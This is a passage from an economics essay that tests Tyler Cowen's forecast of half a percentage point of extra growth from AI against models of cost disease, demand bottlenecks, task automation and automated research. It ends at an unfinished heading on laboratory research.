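| 37% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 15% | 46% |
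| 50% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 18% | 58% |

Even if slow sectors make up half the economy, Cowen's highest figure, AI would add more than half a percentage point to total growth if the other half grew by more than 3% a year, only one point above the normal rate. The size of the slow sectors alone therefore cannot limit AI's contribution to half a point. The forecast also depends on AI doing little for most of the remaining economy.

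Cowen seems to believe this. When Sana's host asked which parts of the economy have no bottlenecks, Cowen replied that there aren't many. He named coding, where he thinks the revolution has already arrived, but said it was an open question how much improvements in coding would help the rest of the economy. He expects call centres to become much more automated within ten years but considers them too small to matter. If software, at 2% of GDP, were the only sector to speed up, it would have to grow 25 percentage points a year faster to add half a percentage point to GDP growth.

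The dispute is therefore mostly about private firms other than software companies and hospitals. Finance, information, and professional and business services together make up about a quarter of US GDP, and much of their work happens at a computer. Two extra points of productivity growth a year in these industries alone would produce Cowen's half-point. Eight extra points would add two points to total growth, even if productivity in government, medicine and schools grew no faster.

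A shift in spending toward slow sectors could offset some of the growth that AI adds. Cowen thinks that what people now call health care might grow to 30 or 40% of GDP, because curing disease is among the most valuable things AI could do and people will pay a great deal for it. Suppose health care grows at 2% a year and everything else at 5%. Total growth is about 4.5% when health care is 18% of GDP, and about 4.0% when it is 35%. The shift would therefore lower annual growth by half a percentage point, as much as Cowen expects AI to add. Oddly, health care would be taking a larger share because of AI's success in it. If AI made treatments much cheaper to produce as well as better, health care would no longer be a slow sector.

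### What a thousand barbers would change

Patel objects that AI could supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers. Cost disease begins when a very productive sector bids up the barber's pay, which cannot happen if workers are no longer scarce. Cowen answers that other inputs would then limit output. He thus treats cost disease as one instance of a more general problem that does not depend on wages.

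Patel is right about wages if machines can cut hair, because the price of a haircut would then depend on the cost of the machine, and a pay rise at Google would not affect it. But cutting hair is physical work, and without capable robots, AI could help a barbershop only with tasks such as booking and styling advice. Barbers' wages would then rise with wages in sectors that improve faster, as Baumol described, at least until enough displaced office workers had learned to cut hair.

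Cowen's reply is harder to assess because it does not show how much the other inputs would limit output. In a barbershop, those inputs are chairs, floor space and customers. A shop with a thousand robot barbers would have far too few customers to keep them all busy, so output would not rise a thousandfold. But haircuts would also become very cheap, and people would spend the savings on something else. Like computing, barbering would then produce plenty of output but account for a tiny share of GDP.

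The slowdown would then come from whatever people bought with the savings. If machines could provide that too, the process would repeat. Trammell and Korinek find that growth rises dramatically in the extreme case where machines do all the work of production. Cost disease persists only where machines cannot do the work or buyers do not want them to.

### Services that people want from humans

Moll and Imas use the term "relational goods" for products whose buyers are paying partly for the human who provides them. These are one group of products that could keep spending away from what machines make, because better machines don't replace this kind of human work. Computers have beaten world chess champions since 1997, for example, but audiences still follow human players.

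Some experiments suggest that the preference is real. According to Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that a random group of others were barred from buying it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, the premium dropped sharply when AI had helped make the product. Buyers saw AI-made goods as easy to reproduce, and so not really scarce. Imas expects spending and employment to move into a "relational sector" as AI makes other things common. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think explosive growth is quite possible, cite a 2021 study by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni that found people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when they buy something for its symbolic value.

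These studies measure how people value particular products. They provide little evidence about what share of a national economy such products would make up, and the effect on growth depends on that share. The assumption most favourable to a slowdown is that human-provided services have no productivity growth, because the provider's time is the product. Under that assumption, these services would need to take 75% of spending to hold total growth to 2.5% a year if everything else grew by 10%, and 92% if everything else grew by 30%.

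Today's service sector is a poor guide to whether spending could shift that far, because in much of it customers don't value the human contact itself. Few people value dealing with an insurance clerk or would pay extra for a human to read their blood test. Cowen gave more selective examples when he told Sana's host that old people will still need a human touch and that humans will inspire and motivate others. Jones mentions arts, music and sports. Teaching small children, psychotherapy and religious services probably belong on the list too. A hospital stay combines both kinds of work, since a patient may want a human nurse but not care who schedules the operating theatre.

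Preferences also change with price and habit. Most of the music people hear is recorded, because recordings cost almost nothing and are available at any time, even though nearly all listeners would call a live performance better. Many parents who say they want a human teacher might choose a machine tutor at a hundredth of the price. But rich buyers can keep bidding up the price of a famous singer's concerts, so spending on them can rise for decades while the number of concerts stays the same.

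Relational demand could plausibly slow growth again after AI has made most other things cheap. But human-provided services would first have to displace most other spending, so relational demand is a weak reason to expect only half a percentage point of growth over the next few decades.

### Whether anyone could buy the output

Cost disease concerns how people divide their spending, on the assumption that they have money to spend. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS working paper published in October, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes a different problem, in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to the owners of capital, who invest more of it in further AI. Investment then rises as a share of output while consumer spending falls, so firms that hope to profit from new AI products face a weaker market.

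In the model that the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes, AI capital can take over a growing share of the tasks in production. Households are either workers or capital owners, and workers spend more of each extra dollar. Firms automate another task or develop another product only if they expect the future profits to cover the cost. The model uses standard values for trend productivity, profit margins and how long an innovation stays profitable, and starts from the actual pre-AI labour share and interest rate.

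The condition on firms is the important part. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 a year and consumers spend 80 of it. A new product would win 1% of consumer spending for five years at a profit margin of 20%, earning 0.8 in total. If developing it costs 0.7, a firm goes ahead. But if automation raises the investment share until consumers spend only 60, the product would earn only 0.6, which is less than it costs to develop, so no firm develops it.

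The model produces four scenarios up to 2060 by varying how far automation can go and how much innovation depends on consumer demand. In the first, human labour remains the limiting input and growth stays at 2%. In the second, a limited productivity boost raises growth by a constant amount. In the third, transformative AI, growth keeps accelerating and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the fourth, the demand bottleneck, growth rises at first and then drops below its old trend because automation stalls. Growth therefore ends up lower than it would have been without AI, whereas Cowen's bottlenecks only limit what AI adds to growth. Labour's share also falls in the fourth scenario, but by less than under transformative AI.

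The invented example assumes that output stays at 100 while consumers spend a smaller share of it. If automation raised output to 150, they would spend 90 at the lower share, and the product would earn 0.9, more than the 0.7 it costs to develop. The argument holds only if the market for new products shrinks relative to the cost of developing them, and a falling consumption share does not guarantee that. AI that automates research should also make development cheaper. If the cost fell from 0.7 to 0.1, the product would be worth developing even for a much smaller group of buyers.

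The result also depends on who pays for innovation. The demand bottleneck requires the rewards for innovation to come mainly from consumers. But in the simple machine economy with *Y* = *AK*, machines build more machines, and firms that invest are customers too. A company with a better chip can sell it to data centres even if households buy nothing. Consumer demand still matters, since investment normally makes sense only if somebody will eventually want the final product. However, the owners of capital could want a great deal, from space travel to longer lives, and they can postpone their spending for a long time.

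How much owners spend is therefore a central assumption. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, capitalised in share prices, leads to about 1.6 cents of consumption. Because that dollar is wealth, the 1.6 cents should be compared with the return it earns. If the return is 5 cents a year and the 1.6 cents are annual spending, owners consume about a third of their return, which is a smaller share than workers spend out of wages but well above zero.

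High saving by owners can even help growth. In Caballero's model (*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, 2026), AI shifts income to owners who save a lot, which lowers interest rates over time. Lower rates make distant profits more valuable and can sustain an economy with much more capital, but an economy that starts with little capital needs a period of optimistic share prices to get there. Interest rates also fall in the BIS's demand-bottleneck scenario, but alongside stalled automation. The two models differ on whether low interest rates can make up for weak consumer markets.

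The BIS lists other uncertain parameters, including how quickly competition erodes AI firms' profit margins and how soon their products and equipment become obsolete. Both affect how long a firm has to earn back its costs. The reliance on consumer spending matters most, because varying it can change the framework's result from accelerating growth to a slowdown, and no direct evidence yet shows its value for advanced AI.

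Governments could also respond. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) agree in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that automation can depress demand and cause a slump, but they find that looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom, at the risk of more inflation. Lower interest rates alone would not restore displaced workers' income, so a lasting shortfall in demand would call for taxes and transfers or broader ownership of AI companies. Imas concludes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that AI would shrink the economy only under conditions that are probably too extreme to occur. Under milder assumptions, he finds that weak demand could push growth from AI towards the lower end of current forecasts.

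## How quickly the remaining human tasks could be automated

The weak-link formula and cost disease both involve a part of the economy that AI can't automate. Machines have long been shrinking that part by taking over one task after another. How much AI adds to growth in a given decade therefore depends on how fast the remaining human tasks are automated, and on whether all of them ever will be.

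### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti estimate that speed using a history of automation that they had ChatGPT compile. For each industry, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that businesses already had to do in 1950 and that people could in principle perform. Across American private business, the average automated share of these tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

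In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year. After twenty years at that pace, the machine does the task for about half a worker's cost, if wages and machine rental prices don't change.

They infer the 3.6 points from how automation affects workers. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer remaining ones, and each weak link gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7% of human tasks a year raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4%. The data show a rise of 2.3%. That leaves −0.1% a year for everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, so faster-improving machines must account for the rest of productivity growth:

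1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The left side is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and 0.35 is capital's share of income. Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. At least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened, because the tasks left to people would have held back the rest of the economy.

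These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and other causes could explain almost all of the growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error. The results have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of their February 2026 talk, reports a gap of 5 points, with automation explaining about half of past growth.

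If the estimates are roughly right, Cowen's extra half-point of growth, from 2% to 2.5%, requires only a small rise in the automation rate, from 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year to about 2.05%. Each additional percentage point in that rate adds about 1.4 points to growth per person. Growth of 10% would take a rate of about 7%, and growth of 30% a rate of about 19%. These figures assume that machines also improve fast enough to keep their share of income steady.

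### A loop from ideas to machines and back

Jones and Tonetti then let the automation rate change over time. In their simulation, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines a great deal and people slightly. As machines improve, they become cheaper than workers at more tasks, which raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Because research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, automating production automates research too.

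They run this loop at two speeds. The slower run continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In that run, growth per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In May 2026, Jones showed slightly higher figures, with incomes 15% above trend and growth of 2.6%.

A 13% gain over the forty years from 2020, when the simulation starts, adds about 0.3 percentage points a year. In this run, growth doesn't reach Cowen's forecast of 2.5% until about half a century from now. But the 2% trend already includes automation at the historical pace, so if AI is how that automation continues, part of the 2% also comes from AI. Jones mentions the pessimistic possibility that AI is the latest technology, after electricity, engines and the internet, to keep growth from slowing.

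The faster run assumes that all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always perform some essential tasks, growth in the model accelerates without limit and income becomes infinite before 2060. In reality, shortages that the model leaves out would prevent infinite income. Jones's newer figures are again higher, at 7.3% and 13.0%, and Bayesian Investor dates the 13.0% figure to 2040.

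The dates in the faster run are hard to take literally, because its economy starts out growing by 4.2% per person, and the actual American economy was not growing at that pace at the start of the 2020s. The run is better read as showing that growth would accelerate without limit about forty years after machines everywhere began to improve like computers.

Why the two runs diverge so much depends on the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Suppose total output is 1% larger, so that research gets 1% more money. Φ is the percentage by which the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person. Below 1, each round of the loop is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at

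*g* = Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

where *g* is growth per person and *n* is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. Above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates without limit. The formula applies when the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it.

Φ is 2.06 in the faster run and 0.95 in the slower one. Long-run growth in the slower run is 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to get close. That figure is very sensitive to Φ, since a Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. Jones and Tonetti do not rerun the simulation with the automation rate halved, but their own approximation suggests a Φ of about 0.6 and long-run growth of about 1.3%. If people's own improvement accounts for the growth that automation no longer explains, Φ is about 0.8 and long-run growth about 3.4%. We can therefore learn little about the distant future from the simulation. It is more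 useful for showing that growth can take decades to speed up even when the loop is strong, because, as Jones writes, machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links.

### If a few tasks stay human forever

Some tasks might never be automated. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. They also simulate an economy in which 3% of tasks are never automated.

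Growth first speeds up, as in the other cases. Eventually machines do the other 97% of tasks so well that further improvement adds almost nothing to output. Output then depends only on the human tasks, and growth in output per person falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. By then workers would receive nearly all income, because labour would be the only scarce input.

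This is one way the stronger reading of "half a percent", in which the economy as a whole barely grows, could come true. Ordinary growth continues under Cowen's bottlenecks, but here it fades too, because most of it came from automating tasks and no more tasks can be automated. Even so, the 0.5% is growth per person, so with the model's population growth of 1% a year, total GDP would grow by about 1.5% a year.

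If permanent human tasks eventually hold growth near half a percent a year, that slowdown would also come after a long boom. People still do 19% of tasks by Jones and Tonetti's measure. By their formulas, concentrating the workforce on 3% of tasks, with unlimited machines doing the rest, would make output per person about 18 times as large, leaving aside other sources of productivity change. Adding people's own improvement, growth per person would average about 8% a year if this took forty years and 3.4% if it took a century.

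Whether some tasks permanently require humans matters little for the next few decades. If automation continues at its past pace, the simulated paths with and without such tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years.

The 0.5% rate has little evidence behind it. Jones and Tonetti say they chose it by introspection, to fit the finding that people improve slowly. They suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one from 1950, if neither had a computer. If the true rate is zero, growth per person eventually stops. AI that helped people with these tasks could raise the rate, but their model excludes this possibility.

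### How far AI could get by 2030

A century-long simulation is of limited use for judging the next few years. Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030, in scenarios that separate what AI can do from how much people use it. They multiply three numbers: the share of human tasks that AI can affect, the share of instances of those tasks that people do with AI, and the productivity gain in each instance. For example, reviewing contracts could be a task, and each review would be an instance.

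| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All human tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

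Without AI, total GDP would grow by 2% a year, so by 2030 the modest scenario adds slightly less than Cowen's half-point to annual growth, and the extreme one adds more than 13 points. The gap comes from all three numbers. Each is between 2.5 and 3 times as high in the extreme scenario, measuring the productivity gain in logarithms, and together they make the effect about twenty times as large. Machines also do 90% of the AI-assisted instances by themselves in the extreme scenario, compared with half in the modest one.

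Under these assumptions, AI would take over about 0.4% of the remaining human tasks each year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 in the modest scenario, 2.4% in the substantial one and 8.6% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario's rate is about twice the 4.2% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. The comparison is rough, because the two papers weight tasks differently and Korinek and colleagues add AI's effect to ordinary growth.

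Cowen expects AI to be very capable but adopted slowly. In the table's extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all human tasks and more than doubles productivity wherever people use it. For productivity to rise only as much as in the modest scenario, people would have to use AI in just 3% or so of the instances where it could help. AI would then do 1.5% of all human tasks in 2030, almost exactly the share it does now. On these assumptions, Cowen's forecast would hold until 2030 only if AI use stayed almost flat or if the gains on individual tasks failed to raise total output much.

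The scenarios stop in 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics, which also makes the 15% a poor guide to later decades. AI can do at most the 62% of human work that the model counts as cognitive, and in the extreme scenario it does almost half of that work by 2030. Without robots, growth would have to slow as less cognitive work remained to automate. Faster research contributes little to the 15%, since the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

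The supply of capital matters more. If investors respond only weakly to higher returns, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%. If they supply any amount of capital at today's return, the gain is 43%.

Most of the people who produced these figures have ties to Anthropic, which sells AI models. Korinek is the company's head of transformative AI economic studies (NPR, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026), and McCrory, another co-author, is its head of economics (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). Jones, a Stanford professor, also co-wrote the weak-link paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The estimate that AI can affect 14% of tasks today comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models.

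Anthropic has an interest in people expecting AI to be important, though its paper *What will our economic future look like?* publishes every assumption and lists criticisms from outside economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

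Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and which path the economy is on (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, so weak growth before then would not rule out the extreme scenario.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults, which the polling firm Morning Consult ran in August 2026. Respondents were asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. More than half (52%) expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees. Fewer (39%) expect it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, and 40% say it never will.

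The survey did not ask for growth forecasts, so Korinek and colleagues used their model to calculate one from the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question needed. The median forecast is 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of forecasts ranges from about 3% to 10%. Anthropic says about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

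Respondents' answers about their own jobs make the median less convincing. The typical respondent's answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but people in cognitive jobs gave a median answer of 27% for their own working hours. Using that figure would put the share of cognitive work AI can do slightly below the modest scenario's and cut the productivity gain by about 60%. People may know their own jobs better than they know contract law or bookkeeping, or they may underrate how replaceable they are. Either way, the survey measures people's beliefs, which are poor evidence of how quickly AI will advance.

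### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

Jones and Tonetti's two simulations extrapolate from the past, one from business as a whole and the other from its fastest-improving industry. Coey argues that AI may change the relationships they extrapolate. Coey expects firms to aim research at the tasks that limit growth, in which case machines could take over those tasks sooner than the simulations project.

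The historical data already reflect some of this targeting, since firms have always had a reason to automate whatever costs them most. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over tend to be those with high labour costs. Coey's objection is therefore strongest if AI makes research easier to aim than it used to be, as a system that can design a gripper for a particular hospital task might. Aiming research at weak links helps less where buyers insist on a human, because the obstacle is their preference.

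Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment in AI. This would change how much firms save when they first automate a task, as well as the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, machines gradually become cheaper than people, so a firm saves nothing when it first switches. If an AI system became much cheaper than people at thousands of tasks within a year or two, firms would gain as soon as they adopted it. Korinek and colleagues assume gains of this kind, with AI cutting the cost of an affected task in 2030 by 26% in the modest scenario and by 55% in the extreme one. Past automation offers little guidance to such a sudden change, which is a good reason to doubt that the slower run describes superintelligent AI.

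Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blog argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for this to show. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show AI completing ever longer tasks, as evidence of a new trend. It expects general-purpose robots to extend the trend to physical work by about 2030.

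The point about the data is fair, but Jones and Tonetti's model also produces growth that accelerates without limit once machines can do everything. The disagreement is about when that happens, so it is narrower than it appears from the growth figures. The evidence for a 2030 date is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work, because METR's tasks are done on a computer, and for physical skills Bayesian Investor relies on research demonstrations of robot dexterity.

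Even if robots could do the work by 2030, they would still have to come into wide use. Cutting the human share of tasks from 19% to 3% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 would mean automating about 37% of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly nine times the computer industry's rate. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of slower automation. Robot cars finished a desert race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, but people still do most of the driving more than twenty years later.

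## Why more AI researchers may not speed discovery in proportion

Automating existing work makes that work cheaper, but new ideas have a wider effect because any number of people can use them at once. When one chemist finds a better battery material, every battery factory in the world can use it. In growth models, long-run growth in output per person therefore comes mainly from a growing stock of ideas. Superintelligent AI could add millions of researchers, but the pace of discovery might rise far less than the number of researchers, because each discovery can make the next one harder, some steps have to wait for others to finish, and many ideas need a physical test.

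### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If research productivity stayed constant, twice as many researchers would double the growth rate. Across the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

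The standard model expresses this as

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is its improvement in a year, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β is above zero if a given growth rate gets harder to sustain as technology advances. When research effort grows steadily by 1% a year, technology grows by λ/β percent a year, and this ratio is the return to research.

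The return to research can be high even where ideas are getting harder to find. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 22 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which implies a return of about 5 doublings in density for each doubling of researchers. The return for the whole economy is much lower: Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the figure implied by Bloom and colleagues' estimates at about 0.3.

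The next table uses the 0.3 figure to show what happens if AI multiplies research effort once and keeps it at that multiple of its usual path. It assumes that productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

| Research effort compared with no AI | Size of economy after 30 years, compared with no AI | Eventual size, compared with no AI | Points added to growth per year over 30 years |
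|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 1.77 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Slightly more than doubling research effort would raise annual growth by roughly Cowen's half a percentage point. Even a thousandfold increase would add less than seven points a year over 30 years, and most of the gain would come early. Research effort would have to keep multiplying for growth to stay explosive.

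According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), some researchers doubt that research productivity has fallen. They think that the measurements are flawed, that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, or that discoveries have become less disruptive while research is as efficient as before. Others have criticised these explanations.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts the decline in research productivity but suggests it may slow progress only slightly, because AI companies could add researchers by adding computing power. This is plausible for research done on computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow 18-fold in about two and a half years, while the research effort devoted to improving chips took more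 than four decades to grow that much.

More research output is not always more useful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a study by Hao and colleagues in which natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, adds that follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22%. Adopters may already have been more productive, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. AI can also broaden the range of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 appeared.

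### When research could speed itself up

Research effort would keep multiplying if discoveries led to more AI researchers. Better software lets each chip do more research, better chips increase this further, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when these feedback loops outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising without limit, a stronger condition than growth of 30% a year.

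In general form, as Cunningham and colleagues present it, the condition is

*ρ*(*M*) > 1

*M* is a table of feedback strengths. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% increase in one input, such as software efficiency or the number of chips, speeds up additions to another. The table's dominant eigenvalue, *ρ*(*M*), measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. Growth accelerates without limit when *ρ*(*M*) is above 1, as it does when Jones and Tonetti's Φ is above 1.

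A simple case shows how little automation this can take. Suppose AI does the same share *f* of tasks in every kind of research and in ordinary production. The work AI can do depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. If it rises by 1%, total effort everywhere rises by *f* percent. Software, chip quality and general technology then improve by *f* times their returns to research, and the extra output pays for more chips. The loops are self-sustaining if

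*f* × (*r*ₛ + *r*ₕ + *r*ₐ + 1) > 1

where *r*ₛ, *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the returns to research in software, chips and the rest of the economy. The 1 is there because an economy that produces 1% more can buy 1% more chips.

Moore's law gives an *r*ₕ of about 5.3, and *r*ₐ is about 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1.07 for software. The bracket then adds up to 7.7, so growth accelerates without limit once AI does more than 1/7.7, or 13%, of tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario for 2030, people use AI for 12% of their tasks, although they often still do part of the work themselves.

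Chips account for most of that total. If the return to chip research fell from 5.3 to 1, the threshold would rise to 30%. Even after the threshold is crossed, the acceleration in growth could take a very long time to show, because just above the threshold each round of improvement is only slightly larger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In this simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The simple condition helps explain why the 5% matters. Fully automated software research contributes 1.07, which is barely enough by itself, and 5% of the other terms adds about 0.33. With that addition, the loops would sustain themselves even if the return to software research were only 0.7.

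Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in AI research. There is little sign that it has done so yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. They also warn that AI could rapidly get better at improving its own algorithms without improving as fast at the broader work that raises GDP.

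### How fast automation has to advance

The 13% threshold is based on the assumption that each 1% increase in AI work raises total research effort by a fixed percentage. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people limit how much additional AI work can raise total research effort. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

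Tadepalli's model of AI research shows what "fast enough" means. With a fixed number of human researchers and unlimited AI help on all other tasks, research effort can't exceed

*L* × (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ))

where *L* is the number of human researchers and *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do. For progress to keep accelerating, this ceiling has to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the human share must then fall by at least 24% per doubling. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, it must fall by 38%.

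Tadepalli's central estimate, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, is that the human share falls by about 61% per doubling, well above that requirement. Software efficiency, meaning how much research a given chip can do, must also more than double, and this condition is harder to meet. He estimates that it slightly more than doubles, with a range from clearly too slow to far more than needed. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations.

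That 49% doesn't account for an important input, the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development (R&D) in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs. Without chips for experiments, even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

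Epoch AI expects the need for experiments to stop most accelerations driven by software alone. If researchers and experiments can replace each other no better than labour and capital do in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, the acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient. Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, and Epoch AI concedes that it could be 1 or more, in which case the limit would disappear.

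### Work that cannot happen all at once

In the model behind the table of research effort, a thousand times the usual effort almost triples productivity in the first year. Standard models like this one assume that enough researchers can always make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026) objects to this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

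His counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then use the results to start again. If two years of a ten-year project consist of steps that must be done in sequence, unlimited staff can finish it at most five times as fast.

Research done entirely on computers also has steps that must happen in order. Each stage of training an AI model uses the results of the stage before. More chips let a company train more models at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single training run. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid repeating each other's work, since anyone can reuse an idea and finding it a second time is worth almost nothing.

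In Trammell's model, useful research effort is therefore limited by either the supply of researchers or the number who can work productively at once, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise the second number. A simulator accurate enough to test many factory layouts at the same time would do so, as do systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast these tools improve:

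- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds and growth can explode.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Only the last case could rule out explosive growth. Even then, AI could add much more than half a point, since a higher steady rate could be 3% or 10%. Trammell thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he claims that the usual evidence for one, especially for its date, leaves out a quantity that hardly anyone has studied. He says no earlier growth model includes this limit, which is a good reason not to take the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation literally.

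AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of a model starts with everything the other copies know, and copies can exchange code and experimental logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could train the AIs on a team to think more differently from one another than human teammates do, though today's AI teams are much less diverse than human ones.

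It should be possible to measure how many AI agents a research field can use. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The limit would be the group size beyond which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit rises.

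### Research that needs a laboratory

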